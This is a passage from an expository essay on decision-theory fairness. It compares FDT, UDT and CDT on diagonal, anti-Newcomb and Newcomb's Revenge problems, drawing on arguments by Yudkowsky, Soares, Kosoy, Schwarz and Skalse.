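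Yudkowsky also describes a narrower class of *action-determined* problems, whose mechanism uses only acts the agent has already performed. He accepts that CDT does very well on these. Newcomb's problem is not one of them, because the predictor fills the box according to what the player will do later.

Yudkowsky and Soares later gave a less formal definition, under which a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They grant that no theory can outperform all others in every setting, but claim that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT on fair problems. They report finding no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

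### Paying for the theory and paying for the act

In 2012, drnickbone included *Discrimination* among his problems for TDT as an example of obvious unfairness. Box A always holds $1,000. Box B is empty if the predictor detects that the player is running TDT, and otherwise holds $1,000,000. Everyone does best by taking both boxes, but a TDT player leaves with $1,000 and anyone else with $1,001,000.

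One way to test a problem is to replace the player's program with a different program that returns the same act. In Discrimination, replacing TDT with a program that always takes both boxes raises the payoff by $1,000,000. In the named-rule diagonal problem, the replacement doesn't change the payoff, because a program that always goes left loses $100 whenever XDT goes left, just as XDT does.

| Problem | Facts about the player that affect the payoff | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
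|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, named-rule version | Its act | Yes | Yes |
| Diagonal, own-copy version | Its act, and what it is disposed to do here | No | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem | Its act, and what it is disposed to do here | No | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with Nozick's rule about randomising | Also whether it randomises | No | No |
| Discrimination | Its act and its theory | No | No |

The named-rule version meets even the narrow definition, because the predictor can set it up without knowing anything about the player. It still singles out XDT, because the forecast is XDT's output. The definition concerns whether the mechanism contains facts about the player, and this mechanism instead contains a fact about XDT, which may also be the player's rule.

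If XDT is a deterministic implementation of CDT, then CDT loses an action-determined problem. A CDT agent picks the better act in such problems when it knows what each act would yield, but to know that here, it would have to know its own choice before making it.

A reader of drnickbone's post tried to expose hidden discrimination by imagining TDT-prime, a program identical to TDT except for some irrelevant detail that stops the predictor from recognising it. TDT-prime would collect the million in Discrimination, but it would lose in a diagonal problem built around TDT as long as the detail didn't change its choice, because that predictor doesn't identify the agent.

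The losing player also lacks an excuse that CDT has in Newcomb's problem. James Joyce argues that one-boxers only get richer in that problem because the predictor gave them better options, including a full opaque box. As Skalse notes, this defence isn't available when the predictor simulates a named rule, because the boxes hold the same amounts for everyone. The rival chose better from the same options. In this respect, losing a named-rule problem looks worse for a theory than CDT's loss in Newcomb's problem.

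### Whether the players face the same problem

XDT's defender might answer that the rival faced a different problem. Skalse separates three ways in which two decision situations can be the same:

- They are *physically equivalent* if the states, acts, consequences and utilities are the same.
- They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents observe the same things before deciding.
- They are *epistemically equivalent* if the agents give the same probability to every proposition.

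An XDT player and a rival facing Skalse's two boxes are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if each knows which theory it follows, their situations are not epistemically equivalent, because an XDT player who learns that it will take the opaque box can infer that the box is empty, and a rival can't. If two problems are the same only when they are epistemically equivalent, then no rival has done better than the XDT player on the problem the XDT player faced.

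That reply weakens the case for preferring FDT because of its winnings. A CDT agent and an EDT agent who each know their own theory can predict their own choices in Newcomb's problem, and so infer different contents for the opaque box. By the reply's standard, they also face different problems, so the one-boxer's million is no longer evidence against CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the diagonal problem in a footnote and suggest another repair. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts like Fiona, their FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. They find this intuitively unfair to Fiona, and would compare her result with Carl's in a game that punishes anyone who acts like Carl. They admit they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

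To find the matching game for a diagonal problem, one only has to replace XDT with the player's own rule. But doing this for every player turns the named-rule version into the own-copy version, where all deterministic rules lose the same amount. This repair produces a tie by ignoring that XDT's rivals had a better answer to the original problem.

### The anti-Newcomb problem

The choice of comparison matters more in the problem that drnickbone called Problem 1 and Kosoy later called the anti-Newcomb problem. The predictor fills the boxes as in Newcomb's problem, but always simulates a named rule, which is TDT in drnickbone's version and UDT in Kosoy's. The table adds a version in which the rule is CDT.

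| Rule the predictor simulates | UDT player gets | CDT player gets |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |

When the predictor simulates UDT, the opaque box is full for everyone, but the UDT player leaves the $1,000 behind. When the predictor simulates CDT, the simulation takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty for everyone and both players take the $1,000.

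Yudkowsky and Soares suggest fixing the comparison by using each theory's result in the version that names it. UDT then wins by $1,000,000 to $1,000, as it does in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. But CDT finishes $1,000 ahead if both players face both versions and add up their winnings, a method that also treats the two theories alike.

CDT's advantage can also be much larger. If the transparent box held $999,000, a UDT player would still take only the opaque box, since $1,000,000 is more than $999,000. A CDT player would take both boxes and leave with $1,999,000.

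Kosoy and Manfred disagreed about what the best theory should do when the predictor simulates that theory. Suppose XDT takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills the opaque box if a separate run of XDT takes one box. XDT then earns $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. A rival who always takes both boxes earns $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000, which is $1,000 × *p* more. XDT can match this rival only by never taking one box.

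| XDT's choice | XDT gets | Best rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Kosoy thinks XDT should take both boxes, because nobody then does better. Manfred replies that $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so XDT should take one box even though a rival can then beat it. The earlier example with unequal payoffs had the same conflict between earning the most and never losing, but only a small part of XDT's payoff was at stake. Here, avoiding a loss means giving up $999,000 to prevent a rival from finishing $1,000 ahead. This is a strong reason to doubt that the best theory must be unbeaten on every fair problem.

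### What a designer should build

In *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy defends two-boxing by changing the standard for judging a decision rule. She argues that a UDT agent should not identify itself by its source code alone, because the programmer who built it knows exactly where it is, for example inside a robot. She therefore judges a rule from the standpoint of its *precursor*, the programmer or earlier program that builds it. She counts a rule as correct if building it earns the precursor at least as much as building any other.

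UDT fails this test in its own anti-Newcomb problem. The opaque box is full whatever the precursor builds, so a program that takes both boxes earns $1,000 more than UDT. If the predictor instead simulates an XDT that takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty whatever the precursor builds, so no program earns more than XDT.

Kosoy also concludes that a UDT agent would rewrite itself if it had the chance before playing. A reader of drnickbone's post had argued that a TDT agent would not, because the simulated agent would also rewrite itself and take both boxes, leaving the real agent with $1,000. Which claim is right depends on the predictor. Rewriting empties the opaque box if the simulated agent gets the same chance to rewrite itself, but it costs the agent nothing if the predictor simulates an unmodified agent in front of the boxes.

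To meet Kosoy's standard, an agent could ask what would follow if its precursor had built a program that behaves in a given way. This works when the predictor simulates UDT, but the predictor could simulate the new rule instead. The agent might then suspect that its precursor builds agents that reason as the simulation does, link its choice to the simulation's, and take one box. Kosoy therefore has the agent imagine that its precursor built a lookup table, which lists an output for every input and doesn't reason. Such a table would be astronomically large for most agents, so she also considers short programs with a time limit.

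Readers raised several objections:

- **Circularity.** Kosoy says that two boxes pay $1,000 and one box pays nothing, but this is true only if XDT takes both boxes, which is the point in dispute. Manfred thinks she is looking for a rule that would choose to build itself, whereas he is looking for the rule that earns the most.
- **Cooperation.** An agent that identifies itself by its origin might not cooperate with copies of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kosoy answers that two such agents do cooperate if their precursors are in symmetric positions, because the output of one precursor then determines the output of the other. In other cases a precursor may have no reason to want cooperation.
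- **Computing power.** Wei Dai worries that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could work out what the precursor in fact built. It would then have to reason about what follows from a statement it knows to be false. Kosoy suggests that the agent could estimate the consequences using only as much computation as the precursor had.

Every deterministic XDT fails the designer's standard in a diagonal problem. A designer who knows that the predictor runs XDT can save $100 by building any program that returns a different act. If XDT randomises uniformly, she can do no better than to build XDT. On this standard, losing might matter because someone deciding what to build can avoid the loss.

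### Asking for less than perfection

Manfred instead thinks that, because every algorithm loses somewhere, it is fruitless to demand a rule that never loses. He asks for "a more generous criterion of goodness". KnaveOfAllTrades likewise says that a failure matters only if some other decision process does not fail in an analogous way but, like Yudkowsky and Soares in their footnote, leaves open what makes two failures analogous. The general point seems right, because a standard that every deterministic rule fails can't be used to choose between deterministic rules.

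Kosoy would require only that a rule be optimal on some reasonable class of problems, such as the decision-determined ones. But that class includes diagonal problems, so no deterministic rule can be optimal on all of it. Excluding every problem in which the predictor simulates the player's rule would also exclude Newcomb's problem. Excluding a named-rule problem only for players who follow the named rule would make the same problem fair for some players and unfair for others.

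A more exact compromise comes from provability logic, where a problem is provably fair if the logic proves that any two agents who choose the same act get the same outcome. For every decision theory that the logic can express, some provably fair problem gives that theory only the second-best outcome while a simple alternative gets the best. But for every provably fair problem, adding a finite number of true axioms to those UDT reasons from produces a version that gets the best available outcome. This enlarged version is a different rule, however, and has its own diagonal problem, as Switcher 2 did.

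Some defenders of UDT add that a rival often wins by computing for longer. A CDT agent that works out what the simulated UDT agent did has to do all of that agent's reasoning and more, so its better result is unsurprising. This explains why a rival like Switcher wins, but not why Always-right does, since Always-right does almost no computation.

### Newcomb's Revenge

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog raised the question of fairness again in 2026, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Much of the post argues that FDT gives no definite advice, but it also denies that FDT agents get the most utility. Its counterexamples are a government that tortures anyone who believes FDT, and a predictor who fills a box with $1,000,000 only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Bentham's Bulldog grants that these cases may seem unfair, but thinks Newcomb's problem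 is unfair in the same way, since it also ties a player's money to their judgement about a decision problem.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had already described the predictor case in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, where he called it *Newcomb's Revenge*. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A demon has tried to predict what the player would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take both boxes there.

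Everyone should take both boxes in this variant of Newcomb's problem, and FDT recommends doing so. Players who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, while those who would take two get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, in which the predictor gives the same advantage to people who would take one box.

The definitions of fairness do give a reason. Newcomb's Revenge pays players for a choice in a problem they may never face, so it isn't decision-determined. Yudkowsky and Soares had explicitly set aside problems that punish an agent for rational behaviour in a different problem. This exception is justified because no advice about the boxes in front of the player could earn the million in Newcomb's Revenge, so a bad result is no evidence about the quality of that advice. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a player can get the million by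 being someone who takes one box in that very situation. But the result in Newcomb's Revenge would matter to a designer who expected her agent to meet the demon, since she should then build one that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the 2026 post replied more broadly that, for any decision theory XDT, one can describe a world where the predictor rewards everyone who does not follow XDT and murders everyone who does. This answers the example of the torturing government, which resembles Discrimination, but not the diagonal problem, whose rules are the same whatever theory the player follows.

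### Deception and the symmetry reply

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, proposes four rules for a fair problem:

1. The agent gets to make decisions.
2. Predictors can simulate the agent perfectly.
3. The agent knows everything about the situation in advance, including what kinds of simulation it might be in.
4. Predictors can only simulate the agent's acts, and have no access to its decision theory.

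Under these rules, FDT wins Newcomb's Revenge. The simulated agent hears that it is facing Newcomb's problem, and the real one hears that it is facing Newcomb's Revenge, so they can give different answers. The payoffs are:

| Simulated agent, in "Newcomb's problem" | Real agent, in Newcomb's Revenge | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $0 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $1,000,000 |
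| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |

An FDT agent that knows all this takes both boxes in both places. It loses only if the simulated agent believes it is in Newcomb's problem, which breaks the third rule. The post argues that once predictors may deceive an agent in this way, any theory can win. It describes a mirror image, *Newcomb's Apology*, in which the predictor fills the box only if the player would take one box in Newcomb's problem. FDT then gets $1,001,000 and CDT gets $1,000. If the two problems are equally likely, their effects cancel out, as do those of a predictor who rewards CDT agents and one who rewards FDT agents.

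A commenter questioned how a simulated agent could know so much. If it is told it is in Newcomb's problem but has good reason to think the real agent is in Newcomb's Revenge, it can infer that it is probably the simulation. Its behaviour is then weak evidence of what an ordinary player would do in Newcomb's problem, which is what the demon wanted to find out.

Another reply in the thread accepts that the problems can't be evaluated separately, and gives an example. In *Mini Newcomb* the boxes hold up to $1 and $1,000. In *Bloody Revenge* they hold up to $1 million and $1 billion, with the billion going to agents who would take both boxes in Mini Newcomb. An FDT agent that is told it is in Mini Newcomb, but thinks it may be a simulation inside Bloody Revenge, takes both boxes, giving up about $1,000 for a chance at the billion. So FDT's answer to Mini Newcomb depends on which other problems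 are possible and how much weight each gets.

Forbidding deception does not eliminate diagonal problems. The predictor gives XDT and the player the same text, all of it true. XDT can know that it may be a simulation and exactly how the game works, and still make the same choice as its simulation. Read strictly, the second and fourth rules mention only predictors that simulate the player, so they might exclude the named-rule version. But the post's arguments against deception and against paying agents for their theory give no reason to exclude it.

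The symmetry argument also fails for diagonal problems. In the mirror image of a diagonal problem, the predictor penalises anyone whose act *differs* from XDT's. XDT always escapes that penalty, but this doesn't make up for losing the original, because a rival that can run XDT escapes both penalties and finishes $100 ahead: it does the opposite of XDT in the original and copies XDT in the mirror image. Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology do cancel out, because nothing the player does with the boxes in front of them can affect who gets the million.

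### How likely each problem is

The symmetry reply depends on giving mirror-image problems equal weight. Let *N*, *R* and *A* be the weights of Newcomb's problem, Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology, with a deceived simulation in the last two. From the payoffs in *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, FDT's lead over CDT is:

$999,000 × *N* + $1,000,000 × (*A* − *R*)

CDT does better only if *R* is greater than *A* + 0.999*N*, so Newcomb's Revenge would have to be at least nearly as likely as the other two problems combined. Schwarz thinks that, without more information about the world, nobody can say whether a one-boxer or a two-boxer would do better. A reader of his post objected that vengeful demons are rare, while people face versions of Newcomb's problem all the time, whenever someone judges by their character whether to trust them. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity,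 reputation and each other, so everyday cases may not have the payoffs that make Newcomb's problem difficult.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses the example of Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying of thirst in a desert. A driver will take the hitchhiker to town only if he expects payment on arrival. FDT agents pay, so they get the lift. CDT agents would refuse to pay once they were safe, so a driver who foresees this leaves them behind. A commenter doubted that this helps FDT with a human driver, who reads faces and doesn't run the hitchhiker's decision procedure.

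How likely an agent is to face a diagonal problem depends on the version. Own-copy problems have everyday counterparts in theft and pursuit, but a predictor has less reason to simulate the same named rule for every player. It might do so if most players followed that rule, so a theory's followers are more likely to face such a problem as the theory becomes more popular. One reader of drnickbone's post concluded that designers should not fix a formal decision theory for artificial agents in advance, since nobody yet knows which problems those agents will face.

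### Rational acts and useful dispositions

Weighing problems by likelihood shows which disposition is most useful, but Bentham's Bulldog denies that a decision theory is about which disposition is most useful. Suppose a reliable predictor blackmails only people who would pay $100 to avoid ruin, so it is useful to be someone who would never pay. Once the blackmailer has made the threat, however, CDT and EDT advise paying, because ruin is much worse than losing $100. On this view, a rational person can do worse than an irrational one when someone rewards irrational dispositions, and the loss is not evidence against the rational person's theory.

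Yudkowsky and Soares reject the distinction. According to Schwarz, they judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* calls the debate an impasse and proposes reading theories like FDT as accounts of commitment. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* grants that FDT may have problems with its definitions but holds that properly defined variants can achieve what FDT attempted.

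Skalse considers a similar defence of XDT. A theory earns its followers $1,000 if it advises taking the transparent box and nothing if it advises taking the opaque one. So XDT may be right to advise the transparent box, even though a rival who takes the opaque one then gets $2,000. The rules of the game and XDT's advice together entail that the opaque box is full, so the rival isn't merely lucky in the way a lottery winner is.

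But the rival also seems to be right. If both are right, two agents with the same options and the same information about the boxes ought to act differently just because they follow different theories. Skalse doesn't see how to make sense of this, and suspects it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.
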